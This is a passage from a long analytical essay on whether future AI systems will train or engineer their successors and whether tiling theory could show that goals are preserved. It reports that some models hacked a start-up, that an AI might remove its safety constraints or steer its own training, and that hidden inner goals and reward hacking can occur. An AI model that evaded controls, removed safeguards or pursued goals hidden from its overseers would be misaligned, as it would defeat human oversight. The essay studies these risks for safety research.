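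The index sorts work by how much of it Claude does, so it doesn't show how much of the 26 per cent goes into improving training. Some of Claude's work at Anthropic would be useful with any method of building AI. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's software interface by a factor of a thousand. Other work clearly improves training, but none of the work Anthropic describes replaces training.

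OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI held back its next models by stopping their training. Its early-September post on automating research mentioned a pause in some of its training after its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

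Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell the systems. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

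In another Anthropic poll, in March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The staff estimate and the August statement could both be true, since people who work faster may still have to wait for computing power or code review. These doubts are mostly about how much AI helps, not about the kind of help the companies describe, which so far fits Christiano's categories well.

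### Below the threshold

The best reply is that all of this evidence comes from systems too weak to make the transition. Someone who expects a sufficiently capable AI to engineer its successor should also expect a less capable one to tune the training code people give it, so both views predict the same behaviour for 2026.

The reply is fair, and a remark by Anthropic strengthens it. Ideas that change the whole approach, such as the transformer (the network design behind all current leading language models), arrive years apart, and most progress in between is incremental. Even AI systems as good at research as the best people might therefore work for several years without producing such an idea, so a short record without one is weak evidence that they never will.

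But the reply also makes the transition very hard to argue against, because nobody has said how capable a system would have to be. Ten more generations of trained successors would count against it no more than the present one does. Someone who expects the transition could fix this by naming an earlier sign, such as an AI writing a program with an explicit decision rule that matches a trained network on a job only trained networks had managed. If Christiano is right that AI systems do things to a small degree before they do them to a radical one, such cases should appear well before a complete engineered successor. If Soares is right about thresholds, they might appear only shortly before it, or not at all.

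The general growth in AI capabilities does not show whether successors will still be trained. The software tasks that Anthropic's models can complete grew from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later, but a system that can work alone for a month may still spend that month improving a training run. In Anthropic's scenario where progress stalls, it might resume with a new architecture that replaces the transformer, but that architecture would normally need training too. So there is good reason to expect the next few generations of successors to be trained, but much less evidence about later ones.

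### A written rule with a learned world model

The argument about tyres is the least likely to go out of date. A successor that acts in the real world will need to learn most of what it knows, however capable its designer is. But an engineered successor could still be a hybrid, in which the designer writes the goal and the decision rule, and training produces the world model, the part that predicts what will happen.

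Similar hybrids already work in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, has the same basic design as the part-trained chess program in Section 1. But games are unusually easy for a hybrid, because their rules are exact and a simple program can check who has won. A system that runs a company would have to learn almost all of the rules its world follows, whereas AlphaZero was given the rules for how the pieces move.

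The delivery scheduler from Section 1 can also be a hybrid. A trained network predicts how many parcels will be late under each possible plan, and a written rule picks the plan with the lowest prediction. A predecessor can see from the design that whenever the successor chooses a plan, no other plan it considered had a lower predicted number of late parcels. This is a general statement about the successor's actions, like line 1 of the 2013 argument, and it holds whatever the weights are. The predecessor cannot conclude that the chosen plan will actually result in the fewest late parcels, because that depends on the network.

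The same gap affects whether the goal survives. Suppose the scheduler considers an edit that would make it minimise fuel costs instead of late parcels, and its network makes a mistake about the consequences:

| Option | Predicted late parcels | Actual late parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rule | 5 | 5 |
| Minimise fuel instead | 3 | 12 |

The rule picks the lower prediction, so the scheduler accepts the edit and loses its goal. In Section 1 it rejected the same edit because it correctly predicted more late parcels. A tiling result could therefore cover the written goal and rule, but only if the learned part predicts the effects of edits well enough. The predecessor would need separate evidence of this, probably from tests.

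Bad predictions may not be accidental, either. Wyeth suspects that even the simplest algorithms that become intelligent would develop inner optimisation, in which the learned part pursues a goal other than the one the designer chose. Such a world model could steer the scheduler by giving low numbers to plans that serve its own goal, even while the written rule worked as designed.

The goal is also only as clear as its terms. "Late" can mean that a scanner recorded the parcel after a certain time, which ordinary code can check. But if the goal is "satisfied customers" and a trained network decides who is satisfied, part of the goal is in that network's weights. Retraining the network could change what the scheduler aims at without changing the written part of the goal, and a theorem about the written part would not cover that change.

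The label "hybrid" can mislead for a similar reason. Many present-day AI agents consist of a language model inside a short written loop, which calls the model for the next action, carries it out and repeats. The loop is readable, but the choice of action comes from the weights. One way to tell the two kinds of system apart is to imagine replacing the learned part with a more accurate one. The scheduler with the scanner would make better plans for the same goal. The language-model agent might start doing something else entirely, so it is still a trained successor, and a tiling result about its loop would establish very little.

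## Whether to work on tiling before any transition

Tiling research may seem premature if AI systems keep training their successors for several more generations. Even someone who expects the transition needs a reason to prepare for it now rather than later.

Nobody has a good way to tell how close the transition is. In 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures published updated estimates of when automated coders, AI systems that can take over programming from people, will arrive. But an automated coder could spend all its time on training code, so its arrival would not be the transition. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. This doesn't date the transition either, because a superintelligent system could still be a trained network, as the scenario's early AI systems are. The scenario was written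 by repeatedly asking what would happen next. If an AI redesigns itself in such a story, the date follows from earlier events in the plot and is not a separate estimate of when training will end.

### Christiano's case for leaving it

Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Soares about self-improvement in Section 3, thought that work on tiling could wait whatever the date. Christiano, in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, doubts that preserving a goal through self-modification is an especially important safety problem. He argues roughly as follows:

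1. Suppose an agent, A, has the same values as people, so that both want as much as possible of some quantity U.
2. A estimates any quantity about as well as people do.
3. A considers an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. How much U to expect in that outcome is just one more quantity to estimate.
4. A therefore has no predictable tendency to overrate or underrate B, and will decide about B as well as people would.

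On this view, approving a successor is an ordinary decision under uncertainty and needs no special theory of self-trust. Researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and if they don't, they can safely leave it to a human-level AI.

Yudkowsky's reason for using proofs was that self-modification requires extremely high confidence. Christiano replies that only a small number of modifications matter. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply an AI's ability to design AI by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14, and by then the work that people did in advance is obsolete. He therefore thinks people should talk about "tens" of changes, not "billions". An AI could also save up small changes until together they are worth 30 per cent. While it waits, it works at no less than 1/1.3 of the speed it could have had, a loss of at most 23 per cent.

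The case for proof depends heavily on this number. To keep the total risk at about 1 per cent, an AI can accept the following risk each time it modifies itself:

| Number of modifications | Acceptable risk for each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Good testing might achieve the figure in the top row, but only something like proof could achieve the one at the bottom.

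Christiano adds that a dangerous bug would have to change the program's goals while leaving it working almost exactly as intended, and the changed program would then have to hide the bug. Earlier versions can watch their successors work, and a single unexpected situation is unlikely to make several different supervisory systems fail at once. However, his ten changes cover only the period before the human research becomes obsolete. Later systems will continue to modify themselves, and they will keep the risk low for people's benefit only if they still have A's goals.

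He also discusses the worry that people might leave some valid pattern of reasoning out of the first AI, which would then regard the pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano answers that an AI that wants to predict events well will adopt any pattern that leads to correct predictions. People likewise trust their own judgement because of its track record, not because of an axiom. This is convincing for patterns of reasoning that predictions can test, but it doesn't extend to goals, because an AI that wants the wrong thing can still predict everything correctly.

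### The first system's values

The argument depends mostly on step 1, where A already has human values. Christiano makes this assumption openly, because he is asking whether self-improvement adds a separate problem for an otherwise aligned AI. But if A has some other goal, the same reasoning leads it to approve successors that serve that goal.

*The AI AI safety problem* (2020) makes a similar argument by induction. If the initial AI is safe, it will not improve itself rapidly until it can keep its successors safe, so people only have to solve the problem once, for an AI at about human level. The essay suggests that the AI might find the problem easier than people do, because its values may be simpler than human values and therefore more stable. That would not help people much, because an AI with much simpler values than theirs does not share them.

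The first system also has to know when a successor is too risky to build. Salib allows that some AI systems might be able to improve themselves but not recognise the danger. Step 2 is meant to rule this out, but it only requires A to judge successors as well as people would, and people have never had to judge a mind more intelligent than their own.

The same dispute continues over trained systems. A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* objects that its plan starts from an AI that people have already aligned. The post's author replies that people do have to align some AI, but that it need not be much smarter than they are, and they would only have to trust it with research tasks that take about a year. In a passage from their book that the post quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses,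 and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving the problem. The post's author thinks that thousands of copies of an AI trusted with year-long tasks might be enough. Neither side has shown how capable the AI would have to be.

Tiling is easier to delegate than alignment as a whole, because people can check a proof from an AI they do not trust. But checking a proof does not show that the theorem's definitions describe the kind of trust people care about. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to join a tiling research project, Abram Demski says that some of the subgoals are mathematical problems, but that new tiling theorems require new ideas and therefore philosophical skill. People could leave the proofs to AI systems much sooner than they could leave the choice of definitions.

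### Dewey's 10 per cent

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, reached a similar conclusion from a funder's point of view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's research on a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, and it included Vingean reflection and decision theory. Dewey thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of this work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. When he took other research into account, he lowered the figure to about 10 per cent.

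Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, had inspired a few researchers but did not seem applicable to real systems. MIRI's work also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. The Open Philanthropy Project had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers about five of MIRI's papers, and tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval.

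His doubts about early advanced systems have held up well, since developers still train them. *What just happened* is an August 2026 retrospective on alignment research. In its comments, an early contributor to agent foundations, the wider field that includes tiling, says the field has little connection to aligning the AI systems now in development. Another commenter defends the search for simple theories of intelligence, arguing that physics before Newton also looked too complicated for a law as simple as F = ma, but concedes that not every field has found such laws.

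But Dewey wrote that a large part of his remaining confidence came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of his time. The transition is one way this could happen. He didn't know how to get much evidence about the theory's usefulness in that case. His 10 per cent is therefore a poor argument against someone who expects the transition, because the two disagree mainly about what future AI will look like.

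Dewey did not want the research to stop either. He thought a 10 per cent chance was worth some money, especially as few others would fund the work, and that MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the research mattered more than it seemed to. By 2024, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who was still working on it, and he had no funding for the project he was advertising. By Dewey's reasoning, that is probably too little effort, though tiling was only part of the work he assessed.

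### Reasons to prepare

In a reply to Dewey in the comments, Soares said he expected that ways of directing an AI's reasoning at the right problems would be "particularly difficult to hack together from scratch late in development". He compared early design mistakes to a choice made in the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice still causes security holes in programs. He did not expect an AI's code to need a literal proof of safety before people could run it.

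Theory is also slow. Twelve years passed between the 2013 tiling paper and the 2025 theorems on agents that maximise expected utility. In the optimistic post's scenario, 10,000 AI researchers work at ten times human speed. If each step had to wait for the one before, they would still need more than fourteen months to repeat those twelve years of work, however many copies ran. A faster transition would be over before they had finished. But very few people worked on tiling during those years, and if that was the main reason for the delay, thousands of copies would shorten it a great deal.

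A company's staff may also have to decide whether to let an AI system replace itself with an engineered successor, when the system has supplied a proof that the successor will pursue the same goal. They would need to ask whether the proof covers only this successor or also the ones it will build, and whether "the same goal" includes the limits that people placed on the old system. Staff who had studied tiling would know to ask these questions. This is the most concrete benefit of preparing, and it requires informed people more than new theorems.

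A commenter on Dewey's post compares tiling theory to temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes work on the same data at once. Such processes can easily overwrite each other's changes or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets programmers state requirements exactly, for instance that any process that requests a resource will eventually get it. It doesn't cover how much memory the program uses or how it looks on the screen. A theory of tiling could likewise cover only some of a successor's behavior and still help people write down what they require of it.

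### Preserving a bad goal

A proof that a successor will keep its predecessor's goal is reassuring only if the goal is good. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes a search for an agent design that people can at least align with "some end goal", which leaves the choice of goal as a separate problem.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the first engineered system has a goal that people can accept. Without tiling theory, any goal has the 0.9 chance of surviving each generation that Section 2 assumed, while a complete theory makes survival certain. After ten generations, the chances are

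| Outcome | Without the theory | With the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Good goal, preserved | 10.5% | 30% |
| Bad goal, preserved | 24.4% | 70% |
| Goal changed along the way | 65.1% | 0% |

The theory nearly triples the chance that a good goal survives. It does the same for a bad goal, but this harms people less than it seems to, because a bad goal that changes at random will rarely turn into a good one. Reliable preservation is therefore worth having in this example, but its value depends on how likely the first system is to have a good goal. If that likelihood were only 3 per cent, the theory would add about two percentage points to the chance of ending up with a good goal.

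The theory could also do harm. Salib expects an AI that cannot pass on its goals to put off building a successor. Published tiling results could end that delay by helping the AI solve this problem, which would give people less time to discover that its goal was bad. Such research might also make AI more capable sooner. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reports that the researcher Wei Dai gave this concern as a reason for leaving decision theory.

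Working on tiling before a transition therefore makes the most sense if other researchers can make the first engineered system more likely to have a good goal. Tiling research cannot do this, for the reasons given in Section 2.

### Trust without a transition

Demski does not think that tiling research has to wait for a transition. He gives four uses for it:

- **Between AI systems:** to find the conditions under which an AI will want to keep properties that matter for safety.
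- **From people to AI:** to understand when people can justifiably trust an AI.
- **From AI to people:** to model whether an AI will interfere with human decisions.
- **In the study of rationality:** to rule out decision theories that an agent would abandon if it could. Most existing ones fail this test.

Using tiling theory between AI systems matters even if nobody plans to let an AI modify itself. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, Demski writes, "we are effectively in a fight with it", because people must make sure it never gets that chance.

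The delivery scheduler's curfew in Section 1 is a constraint of this kind. The scheduler's owners could count every parcel delivered after ten at night as late, so that the program would gain nothing from night deliveries. But it might still move vans overnight to start them nearer to the first addresses in the morning, so the owners would have to count night driving itself against a plan. They can write this into the goal of an engineered scheduler, but with a trained one they can only change the training and see what happens.

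Demski's approach raises a good question about a trained system, namely which safeguards it would remove. Developers can investigate this without a theorem by giving a copy of the system the chance to remove them in a sealed test. A theorem would be more useful where they cannot test, such as with a much more capable future version.

Demski is cautious about how soon theorems will help people trust AI. He thinks the clearest open problems concern agents that cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs, but he can imagine researchers solving every problem in this area without learning much about when people can trust AI. He suspects the area mainly concerns trust between AI systems, specifically when the AI's values are "entirely pinned down in a strong sense". Nobody can say this of a trained network's values, so the part of his programme closest to producing new theorems still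 seems to need engineered systems.

Demski also wants to extend tiling to people who are unsure of their own values, to groups whose members want different things, and to an AI whose concepts differ from people's. Existing mathematical models of an AI learning human values assume that the humans know their values. He calls his ideas about differing concepts "murky and speculative". If this work succeeded, people would have a much clearer definition of a trustworthy AI, but they would still have to find out whether a particular network met it. Demski hopes that safety criteria and designs that researchers agree on will reach commercial AI, perhaps through regulation, but regulators can only enforce a criterion that someone knows how to test.

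A commenter on his call suggests a way to study self-modification in small programs. Researchers would take a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly and has an explicit goal, then damage its code slightly without changing the goal. If the damaged program could edit itself, it should try to restore its original code. They could then repeat the experiment with more damage.

This could be harder than it sounds. Suppose the damage makes the program overlook one diagonal when it searches for winning lines. It will use the same faulty search to predict the effect of a repair, so it will predict no benefit from checking that diagonal. It would have to learn from the results of real games instead. The experiment would be cheap and would give tiling researchers some of the empirical feedback they lack, but it only works if the program has a written goal.

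### A learning rule that the AI cannot change

Another commenter asked whether the theory has to cover full self-modification. They would be more excited about research on AI with a "fixed meta level", where the learning algorithm stays as the designers left it but what the AI learns can become very powerful. Ordinary deep learning is an example, because the network does not change the gradient descent that trains it. The commenter hoped that this restriction would avoid the difficulty Löb's theorem causes for self-improving agents and make it easier to show that the AI ends up with desirable properties.

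Demski replied that he had already lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He preferred results about probability and expected value, and safety proofs about the whole system instead of every action. This removed part of the motive for the proposal. He also asked how anyone could be confident that an AI of this sort was not improving itself. He argued that designers who do not know what algorithm the AI has learned cannot rule out "inner agents which have opinions about recursive self-improvement", and that they cannot rely on what the learning process would converge to, because any interesting system would take too long to converge.

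The commenter answered that a good enough guarantee would show that any such inner agents were too limited to improve themselves. But they thought people were not competent enough to work out the necessary training methods within two decades.

Demski's objection is serious because a network with a fixed learning rule could still write a new AI program on another computer, and that program would be a successor. Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, likewise steers its own training without changing the training program. People would therefore also have to limit what the AI can build and influence, which is more a security problem than a tiling problem. If they managed that, they could postpone the transition and have more time to develop the theory.

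### One agent or every agent

Rice and Manheim make a distinction, originally Demski's, that helps explain why the transition matters to this debate. Researchers who want to build a trustworthy agent need a theory that lets people understand and predict at least one AI system well enough to be satisfied with it, while researchers who have to deal with whatever AI anyone builds need a theory that does this for every system, including opaque networks. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended the more ambitious aim, although John Wentworth, who works on alignment elsewhere, said he was pursuing it.

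For trained networks, a tiling theory would have to cover nearly every possible algorithm, because developers have to accept whichever one training produces. The transition appeals to tiling researchers because a theory for one algorithm might then be enough. But in the original plan, the people with the theory would also build the agent. After a transition, an AI system would choose the design, and it might not choose one that the theory covers. People could require it to, or it might do so to get the guarantee for itself. Otherwise, researchers would again need a theory for a very wide range of systems.

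Critics doubt that even the easier aim is possible or useful. Rice and Manheim cite Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to build on. They also cite Dewey, who doubts that a precise theory would be practical enough for real systems.

Rice and Manheim also describe two more modest arguments for the research. It might make people less confused about agents even if it never produces a precise theory, or it might be of some use to AI safety without being the most important work. The company staff judging a proposed successor would benefit from being less confused, even if no theorem fitted the design. Rice and Manheim do not try to settle the debate, but they report wide agreement that AI safety should pursue several approaches at once. For tiling, this supports a small research effort now, since hardly anyone is doing the work and nobody can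 say when the transition will come. It does not support taking many researchers away from trained systems, which people have to align first.

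## Whether a successor built without gradient descent would be legible

The argument for tiling theory's return expects AI systems to give up gradient descent and build legible successors with written goals. That runs together three questions about a successor:

1. Did gradient descent produce it?
2. Can its predecessor tell from the design what rule it follows and why it acts?
3. Does it contain an explicit statement of its goal?

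For an ordinary language model, the answers to the three questions are yes, no and no. Changing the first answer would not necessarily change the second, because real systems exist for every combination of answers to those two questions.

| | Opaque | Legible, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient descent** | A network trained to play Whac-A-Mole | A weight-sparse language model |
| **No gradient descent** | A language model tuned by evolution strategies | A game-playing program written by an AI agent |

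### A trained network with an AI reader

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can read other networks. They trained a small network on their own version of Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine fixed holes and the player has to walk to a mole to hit it. They then gave the network's weights to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as a list of about 17,000 numbers. Astra had no tools and could not run the network.

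Astra found the three-by-three pattern of holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it misunderstood how to play. In this version, the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them, and that the network avoids the do-nothing action. The holes are easy to find because training leaves the weights for unused squares close to their small starting values, and a person can see the same pattern in a simple heatmap. The effect of each action is much harder to see in the weights.

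The answer to the third question is also no, because the reward for hitting moles stayed in the training program.

### Training without gradients

Evolution strategies are a way to train a network without calculating the slope of its error. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to adjust every weight in language models with between half a billion and 8 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

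1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random numbers to the weights of each copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its reward.
3. Rescale the rewards so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Multiply each copy's random numbers by its rescaled reward, average the results over all copies, and add a fraction of that average to the original weights.

An example is the single-weight model from Section 1, which started at w = 1 with an input of 2 and a correct output of 6. Suppose four copies get the random numbers 1, −1, 2 and −2, and each copy adds a tenth of its number to w. The reward is minus the error.

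| Random number | w | Error | Rescaled reward | Number × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 14.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 17.64 | −0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 12.96 | 1.24 | 2.48 |
| −2 | 0.8 | 19.36 | −1.29 | 2.58 |

The last column averages 1.58. Adding half of that to w gives 1.79, close to the 1.80 from the first gradient descent step in Section 1. We could choose a different fraction, but both methods move w in the same direction. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) likewise describes evolution strategies as approximating a gradient by randomly changing the weights.

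Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The method raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, while the best standard reinforcement-learning method reached 55.1 per cent. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while the standard methods reached at most 0.5 per cent.

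However, gradient descent had already given these models their general abilities. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) investigates whether a similar method could also do this initial, general training, and finds that it needs very large populations of copies of the model.

The resulting successor is as opaque as before, because all its reasoning still happens inside a trained model. It counts as a trained successor under the definition in Section 1, even if gradient descent played no part. The reward again stays in the training program.

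Evolution strategies could even make the transition less likely. Qiu and colleagues found that their models were less prone to reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend). They think this is because the method improves many slightly different models at once, which is harder to do with a trick that works for only one of them. The method also allows rewards that are hard to use with gradient descent. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to reward agreement between a model's answer to a question and its separate answer about what it knows. If such advantages hold for more capable systems, they add to the reasons for training in Section 3.

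### Gradient descent with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept gradient descent but changed the network. They trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so training can't easily spread a single job across a large part of the network.

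The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without losing accuracy, and called the remainder a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later layer uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark the model writes.

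Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over everything the model has read. A very long list dilutes this average, so the researchers predicted that the model would close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A predecessor would need this kind of understanding, because it has to know how its successor will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

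Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, though, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best models. Gao puts the experimental model at the level of GPT-1, from 2018, at most, although t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* notes that there has been no direct comparison. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had picked for their apparent simplicity. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

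None of the circuits contains a goal. A predecessor that understood every circuit in a much larger model of this kind would still have to work out whether the model as a whole pursued a goal.

### Language models that write programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, comes closer to engineering. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a collection of programs that are possible solutions to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the new versions. The best of those go back into the collection, and the cycle repeats.

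AlphaEvolve has helped establish new limits on how well algorithms can approximate the travelling-salesman problem, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to encryption code for Google's AI chips. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Section 8) applies the same idea to an AI agent's own code.

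AlphaEvolve uses a trained model to write candidate programs, but the finished program can run without the model, and anyone who knows the programming language can read it. However, AlphaEvolve keeps programs that score well, whether or not anyone understands why they do. Gradient descent selects weights on the same basis, so a long search of this kind could produce code that people can read line by line but not understand as a whole.

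The goal is explicit, but it is in the evaluator, outside the finished program, and it can be hard to write down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding the rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Those were well-defined scientific problems, so a predecessor that tried to write down everything it values would probably have a harder job.

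### Weng's alternative to changing weights

Weng suggests in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) that editing code could replace some of the training developers do now. Weng used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. The agent wrote a program to play a game, then studied the scores, logs and videos of the program's failures, edited the program and tried again. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had already used a language model to refine Python programs for Atari games in a similar way.

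In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. One of Codex's early programs returned the ball reliably but scored only 387, because the ball had settled into a loop and no longer hit new bricks. Codex found the problem in a video and added a rule to aim slightly off target when the program has not scored for a while. This raised the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and adjustments for the last few bricks brought it to 864, the maximum.

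Codex then worked on 57 Atari games without human help. After about 9.7 million steps of play, its median score was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a human reference score. Two standard programs that train networks reached 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million steps. This comparison leaves out the cost of running Codex, which could be considerable.

The results also varied a lot between games. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long plans, the best program followed a memorised route of 86 movements and could not recover if something went wrong. Weng can't imagine an agent writing pure Python code, without a neural network, that recognises the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

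The Breakout program has an explicit rule but no goal in the sense tiling theory requires. It moves the paddle to where it predicts the ball will land, and never compares plans by the points they would earn. Codex had the goal of a high score, and the program contains only the methods Codex found for achieving it.

Codex's program for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by contrast has both a written decision rule and a written goal, so it meets the definition of an engineered successor. It starts with a rhythmic walk, tries dozens of small corrections in a physics simulator, and scores each simulated result with a formula in the code. It then makes the first move of the best plan. The program scored about 6,000 on Ant, within the usual range for trained networks.

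No trained model runs while these programs play. But Weng proposes a larger system that keeps learning and includes the coding agent that edits the program. A successor of this kind would have a legible part that acts and an opaque part that can rewrite it. If the opaque part can change the written goal, a theorem about the legible part would be of little use for predicting what the successor will do a year later.

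### Networks that an AI writes by hand

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network directly, without training or running it. They called this weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) applies it to steering a real tractor and shows that a neural network can also belong in the bottom right cell of the table.

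Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment with a miniature version of Breakout. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. A trained network in the original report scored 25, but that was probably a weak baseline because better-tuned training scores far higher. One of Astra's networks used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. The researchers asked two AI agents to translate it into Python, letting them analyse the weights but not run the network. The agents took about four and six minutes, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

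The network was legible because Astra designed a strategy first and then turned it into weights. The method does much worse when there is no short strategy to write down. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50 per cent accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent and training gives 97 per cent.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested the method on 20 unpublished games, so the models could not have seen solutions. When the models had to write weights for a fixed network, the best of them solved 56 per cent of new levels. The four strongest models solved 68 to 90 per cent with networks of their own design, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could write ordinary Python programs. However, 93 per cent of the numbers in the networks they designed were exactly zero, and Lehmann describes these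 networks as programs in network form.

If a predecessor wrote a legible network and then trained it further, the training might damage it. In Lehmann's fixed network, the first update of a standard reinforcement-learning method removed most of its ability to play. Other training methods might preserve more of that ability, but any method that changed enough weights could also make the network opaque.

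Astra can also edit existing networks, one of the routes to self-modification that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in Section 2. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights. Astra had found that two layers were making the model repeat itself until it ran out of space for an answer. The repair was clever, but it relied on mathematical ability the model already had, in weights that nobody had explained. *WeightBench* (2026) also finds that AI models still lack the precision to repair large language models without serious damage elsewhere.

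### Extracting a program from a trained network

A predecessor could also train a network, extract what it has learned as ordinary code, and use the code instead. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe AI, described in Section 2, depends on this. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated it for very small networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and keep a running memory. The method works as follows:

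1. Train networks of different sizes on the task, and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it does.
3. Record the memory's values and look for a small number of clusters, which might stand for whole numbers or for combinations of 0s and 1s.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that give the next memory state and the output, and write them as a Python program.

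For example, a network that had learned to add binary numbers had four clusters in its memory, one for each combination of two binary digits, the one to write down now and the one to carry. Another network might store whole numbers on a stretched and shifted scale, so that its memory takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, and subtracting 0.2 from each value and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5.

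The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, failed when it had to write programs from examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 in total. The method's finished programs contain no trained model. However, the researchers included only tasks that their networks could learn perfectly, and all of them involved short lists of numbers.

Astra's Breakout network, which the two agents translated in 2026, was larger, but it already had a program hidden in it. Astra recovered mostly the layout from the trained Whac-A-Mole network. So program extraction works best on networks that have learned something a person could have written as a short program. It would help a predecessor much more if it also worked on abilities that nobody knows how to program, like recognising photographs.

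Even extracting a network's complete program might not reveal a goal. The program for adding binary numbers contains the rule for carrying digits but no goal. If a larger network did pursue a goal, that goal might be explicit in the extracted program, or it might be spread over thousands of rules that only happen to favour certain outcomes.

### Legible to the AI that designs it

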